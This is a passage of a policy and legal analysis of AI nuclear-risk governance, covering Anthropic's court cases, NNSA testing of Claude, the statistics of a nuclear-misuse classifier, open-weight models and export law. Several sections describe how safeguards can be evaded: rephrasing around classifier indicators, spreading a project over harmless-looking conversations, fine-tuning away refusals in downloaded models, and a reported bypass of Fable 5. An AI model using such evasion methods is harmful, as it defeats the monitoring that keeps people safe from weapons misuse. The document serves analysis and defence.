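Anthropic sued in two courts and got different results. Judge Rita Lin in California issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. Staff at some civilian agencies, such as the Department of Health and Human Services, then regained access to Claude, according to TechRadar's *Judge blocks Trump crackdown on Anthropic, restoring Claude access*.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims on 27 August, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). She found that the government had punished the company for publicly criticising it. She also barred certain agencies from enforcing the president's order, according to Engadget's *Judge rules that the Pentagon's Anthropic ban was 'illegal and baseless'*. It is unclear whether DOE was one of those agencies.

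On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's separate designation of Anthropic under another statute. The judges held, by two votes to one, that the Pentagon could treat Anthropic's restrictions on Claude as a supply chain risk even if the company's motives were good. The designation remains in force, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026). It affects work for the Pentagon, whereas the NNSA is part of DOE. The ruling does not bar Anthropic's products from the whole federal government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

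Neither ruling appears to forbid the NNSA to test Claude, and neither requires it to. A judge can stop officials from punishing a company but is unlikely to order them to resume a voluntary project.

Lin found that Anthropic had no hidden access to its models after installing them in national security systems, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. The government had argued that Anthropic might keep such access. The finding matters for any secret test because the NNSA could not safely ask its most revealing questions if a developer could read what government staff typed into such a system.

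### Whether the testing continued

It is not publicly known whether the NNSA stopped testing Claude in 2026, continued throughout, or stopped and later resumed, and the evidence conflicts.

Anthropic's later system cards suggest that its approach to nuclear risk changed. The February card had a short section on nuclear and radiological risks. In June, Anthropic's summary of its catastrophic risk findings for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 covered autonomy and chemical and biological weapons. *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, has no nuclear section in its table of contents.

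But the section might well have disappeared without any dispute. This part of the cards follows Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and the company had dropped the nuclear thresholds from that policy on 24 February, three days before Trump's order. Testing could continue without appearing under the old heading, because Anthropic also uses outside evaluators under its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers nuclear threats.

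Lin noted in August that the government was still discussing a possible collaboration with Anthropic on its Mythos model for sensitive purposes. These discussions make it less likely that all technical contact had ended, but they are not evidence of testing for nuclear weapons knowledge.

There is no clear sign that the work moved to another developer. OpenAI agreed to deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified network just as Anthropic lost its place there, but running a model for the military is different from having weapon scientists test it for dangerous answers.

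### What the agreements with DOE cover

Most of DOE's many agreements with AI companies concern using AI for science. In December 2025, about two dozen technology companies joined its Genesis Mission, a programme that uses AI to speed up research. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes a memorandum of understanding on sharing information and planning joint projects in areas such as fusion energy. OpenAI had already put its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that researchers from all three NNSA laboratories share.

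The announcement does not mention testing OpenAI's models for nuclear risk. It does describe work with Los Alamos on evaluating how scientists can safely use AI in biology laboratories. Although Los Alamos designs nuclear weapons, the publicised safety work there is about biology, probably because OpenAI can discuss biology in public.

Anthropic also joined the Genesis Mission, to work on energy, the life sciences and scientific productivity. About two months before the dispute with the Pentagon, it listed the nuclear classifier among its "past projects" with DOE, so the joint work on the classifier may have finished for reasons unrelated to the dispute. The February system card still described the testing partnership as current.

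Another government body, the AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 to test their models for national security risks before release. Its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, helped test Claude Opus 4.6, but the published parts of that work covered biology and cybersecurity.

#### The cloud for Restricted Data

On 30 June 2026, NNSA announced a cloud for Secret Restricted Data that it had set up with AWS (NNSA 2026). "Secret" is a classification level, which depends on how much damage a disclosure would do, and it is separate from the category of Restricted Data. A computer system that is allowed to hold top secret military plans is not automatically allowed to hold Restricted Data.

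The agency called it the first cloud with "enterprise authorization" for such data, meaning approval for use across its sites. The people who tested Claude earlier may therefore have had a narrower permission, or they may have had to keep Restricted Data out of the system. If they had to keep it out, they could still have recognised a dangerous answer, but they could not have asked some of the best questions, and a correct answer could itself have put Restricted Data in a system not approved for it.

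The NNSA built the new cloud mainly for its own weapons work. The uses it listed included product development, simulation, data analysis and AI projects under the Genesis Mission, but not testing commercial models. An earlier pilot, which began in January 2026, had a similar purpose. The agency's weapons office paid AWS $10 million to try out AI in a classified cloud, according to FedScoop's *NNSA taps AWS for $10M Genesis Mission pilot*.

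Even so, the cloud removes a practical obstacle, because if the NNSA can run a commercial model alongside its classified information, it can compare the model's answers with the correct ones. Weapon scientists who use the model every day will also learn what weapons information it can provide, though a scientist who wants help with a simulation will not search for weaknesses as a red-teamer would.

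NNSA administrator Brandon Williams has said that the government "can no longer set the pace" in AI, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. He was explaining why the agency must buy technology faster. The same pressure applies to testing, because an agency that needs years to approve a new system will be examining models that the public has already stopped using.

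### What outsiders cannot check

Secret testing prevents anyone outside the arrangement from judging whether a model is safe. Anthropic can truthfully say that the government's nuclear experts have examined Claude, but the public cannot tell what the experts asked, how thoroughly they tested it or whether they were satisfied.

Anthropic has published details of its biology tests of a kind that are missing for nuclear tests. In one trial for the Opus 4.6 system card, people with access to the model did about twice as well on a creative biology task as people without it, but experts did not broadly judge any single plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed. Biologists can publicly dispute these results, for example by arguing that the task was too easy or the experts too generous.

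A secret test can give misleading results even if everyone involved is honest, because testers may not know how to get the best out of a model. At the roundtable behind the Federation of American Scientists' report, participants complained that policymakers often do not understand AI models and that AI developers often do not understand nuclear operations. Testers who have only the public version of a model may also assume from a refusal that it lacks the knowledge, when a user who bypasses the refusal could still obtain it. OpenAI's nine experts used a version of o1 without refusal training, and Anthropic uses similar versions for its biology red-teaming. It is unclear which kind of version the NNSA tested.

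DOE and the companies are also not entirely independent of each other. DOE wants the companies' products for its own research, and the companies want its business. The NNSA still has reason to take a dangerous result seriously, since preventing nuclear terrorism is part of its job, but these ties are a reason to have someone else review the results as well.

The best argument against publishing test results is that they could guide misuse. With a table of scores by topic, a weapon-maker would know which model to use and what to ask it. In *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, warns that publications on AI and nuclear threats can create information hazards, where the facts themselves help somebody do harm, and attention hazards, where publicity draws people to a danger they had not considered. The forum therefore releases material from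 its work on these threats only after experts have reviewed it.

Even passing results are hard to publish, because if a company announced every pass, its first silence would suggest that a model had failed. Withholding all results avoids this problem, which is a better defence of Anthropic's practice than the sensitivity of any particular result.

These arguments are convincing reasons to keep scores, questions and answers secret, but they do not justify silence about how the testing works. A company could report which models the NNSA examined, whether it did so before release, how long it had to test them and whether it received a version without refusals. A weapon-maker would gain very little from this information. The same information would have shown whether anyone with access to the secrets was still testing Claude in 2026, the main question about that year.

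People with clearances could check what can't be made public. If the ATOMIC Act passed, members of Congress could receive the sensitive findings in a classified annex to DOE's yearly reports. DOE could also ask a few retired weapon scientists who have no ties to the developer to repeat some of the tests and say publicly only whether they agreed with the NNSA's judgement.

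## The nuclear classifier built by Anthropic and the NNSA

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier, developed with the NNSA and DOE's national laboratories, designed to detect when users ask for dangerous nuclear information, which testing a model's answers cannot do. The classifier did well on a few hundred invented prompts, and Anthropic began using it on some of Claude's conversations. But the test was too small to establish how often it raises false alarms, which matters a great deal because such requests are rare.

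### How Anthropic and the NNSA built it

NNSA staff drew on their red-teaming of Claude to write a list of indicators that separate work on nuclear weapons from ordinary discussion of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They kept the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff use it. Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams then turned it into a classifier that could label conversations as they happened.

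To check the classifier, Anthropic needed examples whose correct labels it already knew. The NNSA supplied example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more, some concerning and some benign. It avoided using real conversations to protect users' privacy, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the generated prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic refined the classifier in response, and they repeated the cycle.

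The NNSA could give Anthropic a list of indicators without confirming any answers about weapon design, but Anthropic may not know why a particular indicator is on it. If a user rephrases a question to avoid the indicators, Anthropic's staff may not recognise it as the same question. The list will also become outdated, because the NNSA wrote it after a year of testing models that mostly answered questions, and the record may look very different when someone hands a whole project to a newer model.

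### What the test found

In Anthropic's preliminary test, the classifier detected 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. FedScoop reports that the test used more than 300 prompts.

These percentages are enough to work out roughly how many prompts of each kind there were. The counts below are calculations, not figures that Anthropic reported. Every error was a concerning prompt that the classifier missed. The misses were 5.2% of the concerning prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the prompts (3.8 divided by 5.2) must have been concerning. For a test of 300 prompts, that gives:

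| | Flagged | Labelled benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerning prompts | 208 | 11 | 219 |
| Benign prompts | 0 | 81 | 81 |

The real total was slightly higher. Twelve misses among 231 concerning prompts, together with 85 benign ones, would match all three published percentages.

The classifier can miss a harmful conversation, which lets through someone who may be trying to build a weapon, or raise a false alarm about a harmless one, which wastes a reviewer's time or annoys a student. These errors are easy to confuse. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* at first described the 5.2% as false alarms, and later corrected this.

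The classifier raised no false alarms in the test, but the test included only about 81 benign prompts. By the statistical rule of three, if something never happens in *n* independent trials, its true rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Here that limit is about 3.7%, so the classifier could wrongly flag one benign conversation in 30 and still have produced this result by chance. If its true false alarm rate were 1%, it would get through 81 benign prompts without an error about 44% of the time.

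The miss rate estimate is more reliable because it is based on a larger number of concerning prompts. By a similar calculation, the true miss rate on prompts like these is probably between 3% and 9%.

Real conversations may differ from the test prompts, however. All the prompts came from the NNSA's examples, and the classifier from the NNSA's indicators, so the test mostly measured whether Anthropic had turned the agency's ideas into software correctly. It could not reveal a kind of dangerous conversation that the NNSA had not thought of. Anthropic also refined the classifier over several rounds, and its announcement is unclear about whether the final figures come from prompts held back from that process. If they don't, they probably overstate how well the classifier works.

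### Why rarity makes false alarms so important

About three quarters of the test prompts were concerning, but almost no real traffic is. If ten conversations in a million are concerning and the classifier detects 94.8% of them, it catches nine or ten. The number of false flags then depends only on the false alarm rate. The figures in this table are again calculations, and the ten in a million is an assumption.

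| False alarm rate | False flags per million conversations | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% (the upper limit from the test) | About 37,000 | 1 in 3,900 |
| 1% | About 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.001% | About 10 | About half |

A reviewer who has read hundreds of harmless conversations in a row may well skim a harmful one. For half of its flags to be real, the classifier would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000. Confirming that rate by the rule of three would take about 300,000 benign conversations with no false alarms.

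The table is too pessimistic in one respect. It assumes that the classifier is equally likely to flag any benign conversation by mistake, but most people ask about recipes, homework or software, which a nuclear classifier should hardly ever mistake for weapons work. The benign prompts in the test were presumably about nuclear subjects, where mistakes are more likely. If only 1,000 of the million conversations touch on anything nuclear, a 1% false alarm rate on those gives about ten false flags, roughly as many as the correct ones. The classifier's usefulness therefore depends on how often it wrongly flags the huge majority of conversations that have nothing to do with nuclear subjects, and the published test did not measure this.

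The headline accuracy of 96% doesn't help answer this question. A classifier that labelled every conversation benign would never catch anyone, yet it would be right 99.999% of the time on the traffic in the table, compared with only 27% in Anthropic's test.

#### Choosing between misses and false alarms

A developer can usually set a classifier to flag more, so that it misses less but raises more false alarms. Anthropic's nuclear classifier raised no false alarms and missed about one in 20 of the cases it should have flagged, so it was set somewhat leniently. That was reasonable for a new tool whose flags might need further review.

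Anthropic made the opposite choice in biology when it released Claude Fable 5 in 2026. It expected many false alarms that would frustrate legitimate users, but accepted them because misuse of the model in biology could be catastrophic. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the company does not recommend Fable 5 or its successor, Fable 5.1, for professional biology research.

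False alarms do less harm under this newer system. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, a less capable model can usually answer it, so a harmless user gets a weaker answer and no employee has to read anything. Ten thousand false flags are a serious burden if people must review them, but a much smaller one if 1% of users briefly get an older model instead. The same method could make a stricter nuclear classifier tolerable, provided that the older model can't give the dangerous answer either.

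The Fable classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files and web search results. A nuclear classifier needs to do the same, because a user can upload several technical papers and then ask an innocent-looking question about what they have in common.

### What happened on real conversations

Anthropic introduced the classifier as an experiment on an unspecified percentage of Claude's traffic. That percentage limits how many concerning conversations the classifier can catch. If it examined a tenth of all conversations at random, for example, it would catch only about 9.5% of the concerning ones. But a user who had 50 such conversations would have about a 99% chance of being flagged at least once, if the chances were independent. They probably aren't, because a user who has found wording that gets past the classifier can use it again.

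The classifier soon raised false alarms, flagging conversations that were only about current events during a period of news about nuclear weapons and the Middle East. A second tool, which Anthropic calls hierarchical summarization, reviews several flagged conversations together. With this extra context, it correctly identified the conversations as harmless.

This combination is sensible because the second review only has to cover the conversations that the classifier flags. If it cleared 99% of the 10,000 false flags in the earlier example, people would have about 100 left to read. But the second review can also clear a real case by mistake, and it does not cover conversations that the classifier missed. A careful user could spread a project over many conversations that each look harmless. The second tool might detect the pattern if it processed them together, but it would not receive them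 because none had been flagged.

The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's red-teamers, who were sending deliberately concerning prompts and did not know it was running. This was a better test than the synthetic one in one respect, because the testers were not writing prompts for this classifier. But they were also not trying to get past it, and professional testers may ask more bluntly than a spy would. Anthropic did not describe any case of the classifier catching a real attempt at misuse.

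The classifier's misses on live traffic are hard to measure because nobody reads the conversations it doesn't flag. Anthropic could estimate them by regularly planting test prompts among the real ones, as its testers did by accident. It could then publish the share that the classifier caught without revealing anything about weapons.

### Whether there is anything to protect

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks the exercise is largely for show. She has a background in nuclear safety, and the institute is a research group that is often critical of the AI industry. In the institute's summary of her view, Anthropic's promise that Claude will not help anyone build a nuclear weapon is "security theater". She reasons that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it cannot reveal them and the classifier is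 pointless.

Her argument also casts doubt on the list of indicators. If the NNSA's testers got nothing dangerous out of Claude, they may have asked the wrong questions, or Claude may have lacked the information. A list based on such tests could miss conversations in which a model with more information would give dangerous answers.

This is a strong objection to any suggestion that the classifier was guarding known secrets in 2025. It has weakened since then because models can now work out results that were not in their training data, as the cryptographic discoveries showed. Part of Anthropic's stated reason for the project was also that developers need to watch for dangerous technical knowledge as models become more capable. A developer that waited until its model could design a weapon would build the safeguard too late.

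The classifier can also be useful when the model contains no secret information, since it flags people who seem to want a weapon. Somebody who spends a week asking Claude for bomb designs deserves attention even if every answer is wrong. Khlaaf is still right that outsiders should not be very reassured by the results. If a model fails to help because it lacks the knowledge, its developer can easily credit the safeguard.

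The NNSA could settle part of this dispute by testing the classifier on its own secure computers. It could give a model real weapons information, have testers try to extract it, and check whether the classifier flagged the conversations that revealed secrets. The NNSA would have to keep the details classified, but it could tell Anthropic how many of those conversations the classifier missed.

#### Theft and sabotage

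The classifier looks for weapons development, but some experts are more worried about other nuclear crimes. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum held workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation on threats to civilian nuclear sites. According to the Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), the experts at the workshops thought the worst outcomes were theft of material that could be used in a weapon and sabotage that released a great deal of radiation. They also thought AI might help an attacker combine scattered public information about a site, plan the attack or deceive the staff.

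The Forum chose this subject partly because people can study it without classified weapons information. It also considers access to material, rather than dangerous knowledge, the main obstacle for a malicious group, as critics of secrecy have argued for decades.

Conversations about such crimes might contain no weapons physics. A user might ask for help writing a convincing email to a plant employee, or how a company arranges its deliveries. The Frontier Model Forum notes that in this area it is hard to find specialised knowledge that is harmful by itself. A classifier built to flag weapons work and allow discussion of nuclear energy could easily label these conversations benign. Anthropic's more general safeguards against hacking and violence may be more likely to catch them. The NNSA could write a second list for theft and sabotage, but it would probably produce many more false alarms,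 since engineers and safety inspectors ask about the same plants every day.

### Whether other developers have adopted it

There is no public evidence that any other developer uses the classifier. In August 2025 Anthropic promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool.

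The Frontier Model Forum has a group working on AI and nuclear threats, whose web page lists one news item, the Axios article about the classifier. In a January 2026 paper, the Forum says developers "could" apply classifiers that flag keywords and links to Anthropic's account, but it does not report that any developer has done so. Other members may have adopted something similar without announcing it, since the Forum is cautious about publishing on this subject.

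The spokesperson's word "easily" applies best to the method, which any large developer could copy because generating prompts and training a classifier are routine work. But the list of indicators is not public, and the value of the test came from the NNSA's checks. Another company would need the agency to share the list and spend time checking its results, and would have to adjust the classifier to its own users and models. Anthropic described the plan as one for developers to follow "in partnership with NNSA", and no statute requires the agency to accept a new partner.

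Keyword filters would be an easier but poor substitute for the classifier. They would flag history students as well as bomb-makers, and bomb-makers could avoid them by using other words.

### Whether it still runs

It is unclear whether Anthropic still used the classifier in late 2026. Anthropic says that classifiers on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 check every request for offensive hacking, much of biology, attempts to copy the model, and a narrow range of work on building AI. Nuclear weapons are not on this list, but Anthropic gives the list to explain why users see their conversation switch to another model. The 2025 classifier flagged conversations for review without switching models, so Anthropic could be running it on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 without users noticing.

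Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its seven areas include biology and conventional weapons, but not nuclear weapons. The omission is weak evidence that Anthropic found no notable nuclear case in those months. It is not evidence that the classifier was off, because the company chose the most notable cases and a monitor for a very rare crime may detect nothing for years.

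When Anthropic called the classifier a past project with DOE, it meant the joint development. Anthropic can run the finished tool alone. But if the NNSA stopped cooperating after the president's February 2026 order, there may be nobody with access to nuclear secrets updating the indicators or checking the labels.

### What it adds to the law

The Atomic Energy Act mostly operates after somebody has disclosed a secret or officials have learned that somebody is about to. A classifier can detect a dangerous conversation while it is still going on, so the developer can block further answers or close the account. The developer can also pass the information to officials, who can use it to investigate or seek an injunction, but the Act does not require developers to report suspicious users. Anthropic says it shares intelligence about misuse with the authorities "where appropriate", which leaves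 the decision to the company.

The classifier cannot determine whether an answer is Restricted Data, because it sorts conversations by their apparent purpose, while the Act defines Restricted Data by subject matter. It may flag a teenager who demands a bomb design and gets only nonsense, and miss a correct, secret answer to a physicist's innocent question. Only DOE can decide whether either answer is Restricted Data, and neither the classifier's label nor the NNSA's approval of the test prompts is such a decision.

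A flag could still matter in court, because the lesser disclosure offence depends on what the developer had reason to believe. A flag alone would be weak evidence, since if only one in a thousand is correct, it gives the company little reason to believe that anybody will use its model's answer to harm the United States. The evidence would be much stronger once an employee had read the conversation and concluded that the flag was correct. As with testing, the law therefore gives companies a small reason not to review flagged conversations. Congress could remove that reason by protecting developers that promptly report what their classifiers find.

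The records of flagged conversations also need protection, because they bring together the answers most likely to contain Restricted Data, probably on computers that DOE has not approved for it. A foreign spy would rather steal these records than search through everything the model has written. Anthropic and the NNSA could agree on how to store them and when to hand them over, but the Act does not require an agreement. Anthropic could also switch the classifier off without breaking the Act or having to tell DOE.

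## Models released for download or built abroad

The developer of a closed model can block a dangerous answer, close an account or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up these powers, and if it is a foreign company, American courts may have little power over it. This limits what both the Atomic Energy Act and separate nuclear thresholds can achieve, because a judge cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied, and a company's threshold does not bind a competitor that never adopted one.

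Users can also remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. A classifier like Anthropic's is separate software that runs on the developer's computers, so someone who runs the model at home leaves it out. If the developer trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, the user can train it a little more until it stops refusing. Zhang and Henderson call filtering open-weight models "extremely difficult".

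An injunction works only against people whom the court can punish for ignoring it. A company in Beijing with no office or assets in the United States could disregard one. To prosecute its staff, the government would have to arrest or extradite them. It would also have to persuade a judge that the Act applies to what they did in China, because courts presume that Congress legislates only for the United States unless it indicates otherwise. DOE's rule on private information is limited to persons in the United States, so it does not cover a weapon design that a Chinese company's model produced in China.

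### How far behind open models are

In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model. Raschka (2026) calculated this gap in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using a general index of AI ability from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score.

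| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (United States) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon (United States) | 175 |

The lag grows each day after a release. By 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

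Other estimates of the gap are somewhat longer. The UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. For most of 2025, the institute had put the gap at six to ten months. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated a gap of 4.4 months in September, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

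None of these figures measures knowledge of nuclear weapons, where the gap could be larger or smaller. Raschka also notes that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

Most people who download the largest models cannot run them. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and the setup that Mozilla describes uses at least 64 specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top of Mozilla's chart, and the best one that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. The need for this hardware stops small groups that cannot afford it, but those groups are also unlikely to have plutonium. A government with a secret weapons programme could easily buy the computers, and nobody outside would see what it asked the model.

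### The export rule for nuclear technology

A developer that avoids disclosing Restricted Data may still break an export rule. Part 810 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires people and companies under American jurisdiction to get DOE's authorisation before helping foreigners with certain nuclear technology. The rule covers most steps in making nuclear fuel and bomb material, including enriching uranium, running reactors and reprocessing spent fuel. It concentrates on bomb material, as critics of secrecy think controls should.

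The Department of Energy's (2015) revision of Part 810 applies to unclassified information. An authorisation does not permit anyone to share classified information, or to help with an activity that they have reason to know is for developing a nuclear explosive. The rule therefore mainly governs knowledge that is unclassified but not public, such as a company's unpublished reactor designs.

Some of its definitions could cover what a chatbot does. "Assistance" includes instruction, training and consulting, and "technical data" includes manuals, algorithms and computer code that can affect the production of special nuclear material. A chatbot that coached a foreign engineer through an enrichment problem would seem to be providing assistance. The developer could argue that it had not transferred anything itself and did not know about the conversation. That would be a good defence to a criminal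 charge, since criminal penalties are for wilful violations, but perhaps a weaker one against an injunction.

DOE treats telling a Chinese citizen in the United States about reactor technology as an export to China, unless the person is a permanent resident or has a protected status such as asylum. Chatbot providers rarely know their users' citizenship.

Companies can generally supply 51 destinations without advance approval, including Thailand, which the Department of Energy (2026) added to the list. They must still report to the department within 30 days of starting such work, and they need specific approval to share enrichment or reprocessing technology with any foreign country.

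#### Public information under Part 810

Part 810 exempts publicly available information, publicly available technology, and the results of fundamental research. A chatbot that repeats a textbook to a foreigner therefore does not violate it.

The exemption may not cover a new combination of public facts. The Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions* considers a company that wants to give a foreign customer seminars based on published material. The material is exempt, but the department warns that "interpretation or analysis" of it may fall under the rule if the analysis is not public. A capable chatbot produces this kind of analysis. But the first 62 questions and answers do not mention AI, and the last two of these date from April 2019, before chatbots could do much engineering.

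The exemption for "publicly available information" also seems to cover open weights on a public website, since the term means information in any form that anyone can get without restriction. Oddly, a developer that sells access to a closed model could then need authorisation for some of the model's answers, while one that gives the same model away could argue that the rule does not apply. DOE might answer that the public has the weights but not the analysis, which does not exist until somebody runs the model. But the user runs it on their own computer, so the developer transfers nothing to them at that point.

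Part 810 is better than the secrecy rules in one respect, because a company can ask in advance whether the rule covers an activity. DOE normally replies within 30 days, and a written interpretation from its General Counsel binds the department. DOE also encourages companies to report their own violations and takes such reports into account. Developers have no similar right to find out whether a model's answer is Restricted Data. DOE could copy much of the Part 810 procedure for them, though it would have to keep some replies classified.

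### What other countries control

The United States wrote its export controls partly to follow the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which governments coordinate their nuclear exports. The IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016) lists 48 member governments, including China, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each government carries out the guidelines through its own law, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission names Part 810 as one of the American rules that do so.

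The Nuclear Suppliers Group's controls on technology do not apply to information "in the public domain" or to "basic scientific research", according to a text of the guidelines published by the South African government. American law has no such exemptions for Restricted Data. If a Chinese company published a model that could explain an unpublished enrichment method, an American court could treat the explanation as Restricted Data, while the company could tell its own government that the model was in the public domain. The United States might appeal to the group's broader principle that suppliers should authorise a transfer only when satisfied that it would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons or to nuclear terrorism. But that principle depends on a government authorising each transfer, and people can download a published model without government authorisation.

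A public-domain exemption makes sense for export controls, which cannot stop foreigners from reading published books. It makes less sense for publicly available model weights, because the model may be able to produce a dangerous answer that nobody knows yet.

#### British law

Britain restricts some nuclear information without making it secret from the moment it is created. Section 11 of the Atomic Energy Act 1946 makes it an offence to give an unauthorised person, without a minister's consent, information that one knows describes an existing or proposed plant for producing or using atomic energy, or how such a plant works. The information need not come from the government, so the section can apply to an independent engineer.

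But section 11 exempts information that became public without a breach of the section, and the minister should not withhold consent if the information does not matter for defence. The section's wording also fits reactors and enrichment plants better than weapon designs. It probably would not cover an engineer's calculation that describes no actual or proposed plant, whereas the American definition covers "all data concerning" its subjects.

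The Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 goes further in two areas. Section 79 makes it a crime to disclose information that might prejudice the security of nuclear sites or nuclear material, if the person intends this or is reckless about it. Section 80 lets the government make regulations prohibiting disclosures about uranium enrichment. Both can apply to information that somebody worked out independently.

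Recklessness generally means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk. This could be easier to prove against an AI developer than that it had reason to believe somebody *would* use the data to harm the country or help a foreign one. A company that tested its model, found that it could help someone break into a nuclear site and released it anyway might well be reckless. A company that never tested its model might not be, so British law also gives developers a reason not to test. Section 79 covers theft and sabotage, which worry some experts more than weapon design and which American secrecy law mostly leaves to other statutes.

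A British prosecutor would have as much trouble as an American one in reaching a developer in Beijing.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

In June 2026, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order is the best recent evidence of what the US government can do about a model it considers dangerous. It was prompted by cybersecurity concerns, but the department could presumably use the same power against a model that gave nuclear help.

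The department relied on national security export controls, according to Fortune (2026). It presumably used its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, but outsiders cannot confirm this because the order is unpublished. The ban on foreign nationals included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, much as DOE treats nuclear technology under Part 810.

#### The government's account

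Officials worried that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about this danger, according to Axios' *They screwed us*. The order came the next day. An administration official told Axios that Anthropic had known someone could bypass the safeguards and released the model anyway. Officials also accused the company of failing to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity.

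The White House had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, saying the company had given access to its Mythos model to a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic described the entity as a global telecommunications company and said Anthropic had withdrawn the access without needing to be threatened.

#### Anthropic's account

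Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June and did not give specific details of the concern. Officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration that had found a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

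Anthropic also pointed to thousands of hours of testing before release, in which the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute took part. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of requests. The company argued that no leading developer could release anything if one narrow bypass were enough to recall a model. It told Axios that the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release.

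Amrith Ramkumar of the *Wall Street Journal* told Sy and Hudgins on the PBS NewsHour that several cybersecurity experts who had seen Amazon's report thought the government had overreacted. Dozens of researchers and technology workers wrote in an open letter that the order had taken the best models away from people who defend computer systems. The government has published too little for anyone to judge independently whether the bypass was serious, but Anthropic's account is specific enough for experts to check.

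The Commerce Department gave permission to restore the models about 19 days after the order, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 1 July in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*.

### Whether the order makes nuclear thresholds unnecessary

A sceptic about thresholds could find the order reassuring. The government made Anthropic withdraw two leading models within hours, without a judge, a new statute or any agreed definition of what the models must not do. If the NNSA found that a closed model was giving out weapon designs, the Commerce Department could have it taken offline over a weekend while DOE's lawyers prepared a case under the Atomic Energy Act. The department would also have a far stronger justification than a few software flaws.

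Barring foreigners did little about the danger officials described, because an American hacker can use a bypass as easily as a foreign one. Officials presumably chose that restriction because export law is about foreigners. In practice, the restriction also shut out every American customer. Axios described the order as "a blunt instrument" that the government had used in haste instead of a scalpel.

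The two sides also had not agreed on what made a bypass serious. Anthropic thought what mattered most was whether it gave users more than other public models did, while the government seems to have considered any bypass of such a capable model alarming. Agreeing on a threshold before the release could have settled this. It might also have let officials choose a smaller remedy, such as blocking one kind of request until Anthropic fixed the flaw.

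However, a threshold might not have prevented the clash. Anthropic had tested its safeguards with the government's help, and officials still acted within about a day of a phone call from a rival company's chief executive. People on both sides blamed poor communication. Because officials can disregard a written standard if they are free to ignore it, Anthropic wants a statute with a transparent process to be the source of the power to block models.

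The case for agreeing on a threshold in advance is stronger for nuclear weapons. Anthropic complained that it had received no written evidence, but if the danger involved a weapon design, officials would have a good reason not to send any. Without employees with the right clearances, the company could not dispute the finding or repair the model. DOE and each large developer could agree beforehand on who would judge the model, which employees could see the evidence and what the company would switch off first. They could keep the threshold classified.

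### What the government could do about open models

The June order worked because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled. Once a developer has published a model's weights, no one can suspend access to the model. The Commerce Department's export rules also exclude most published software and technology, much as Part 810 does.

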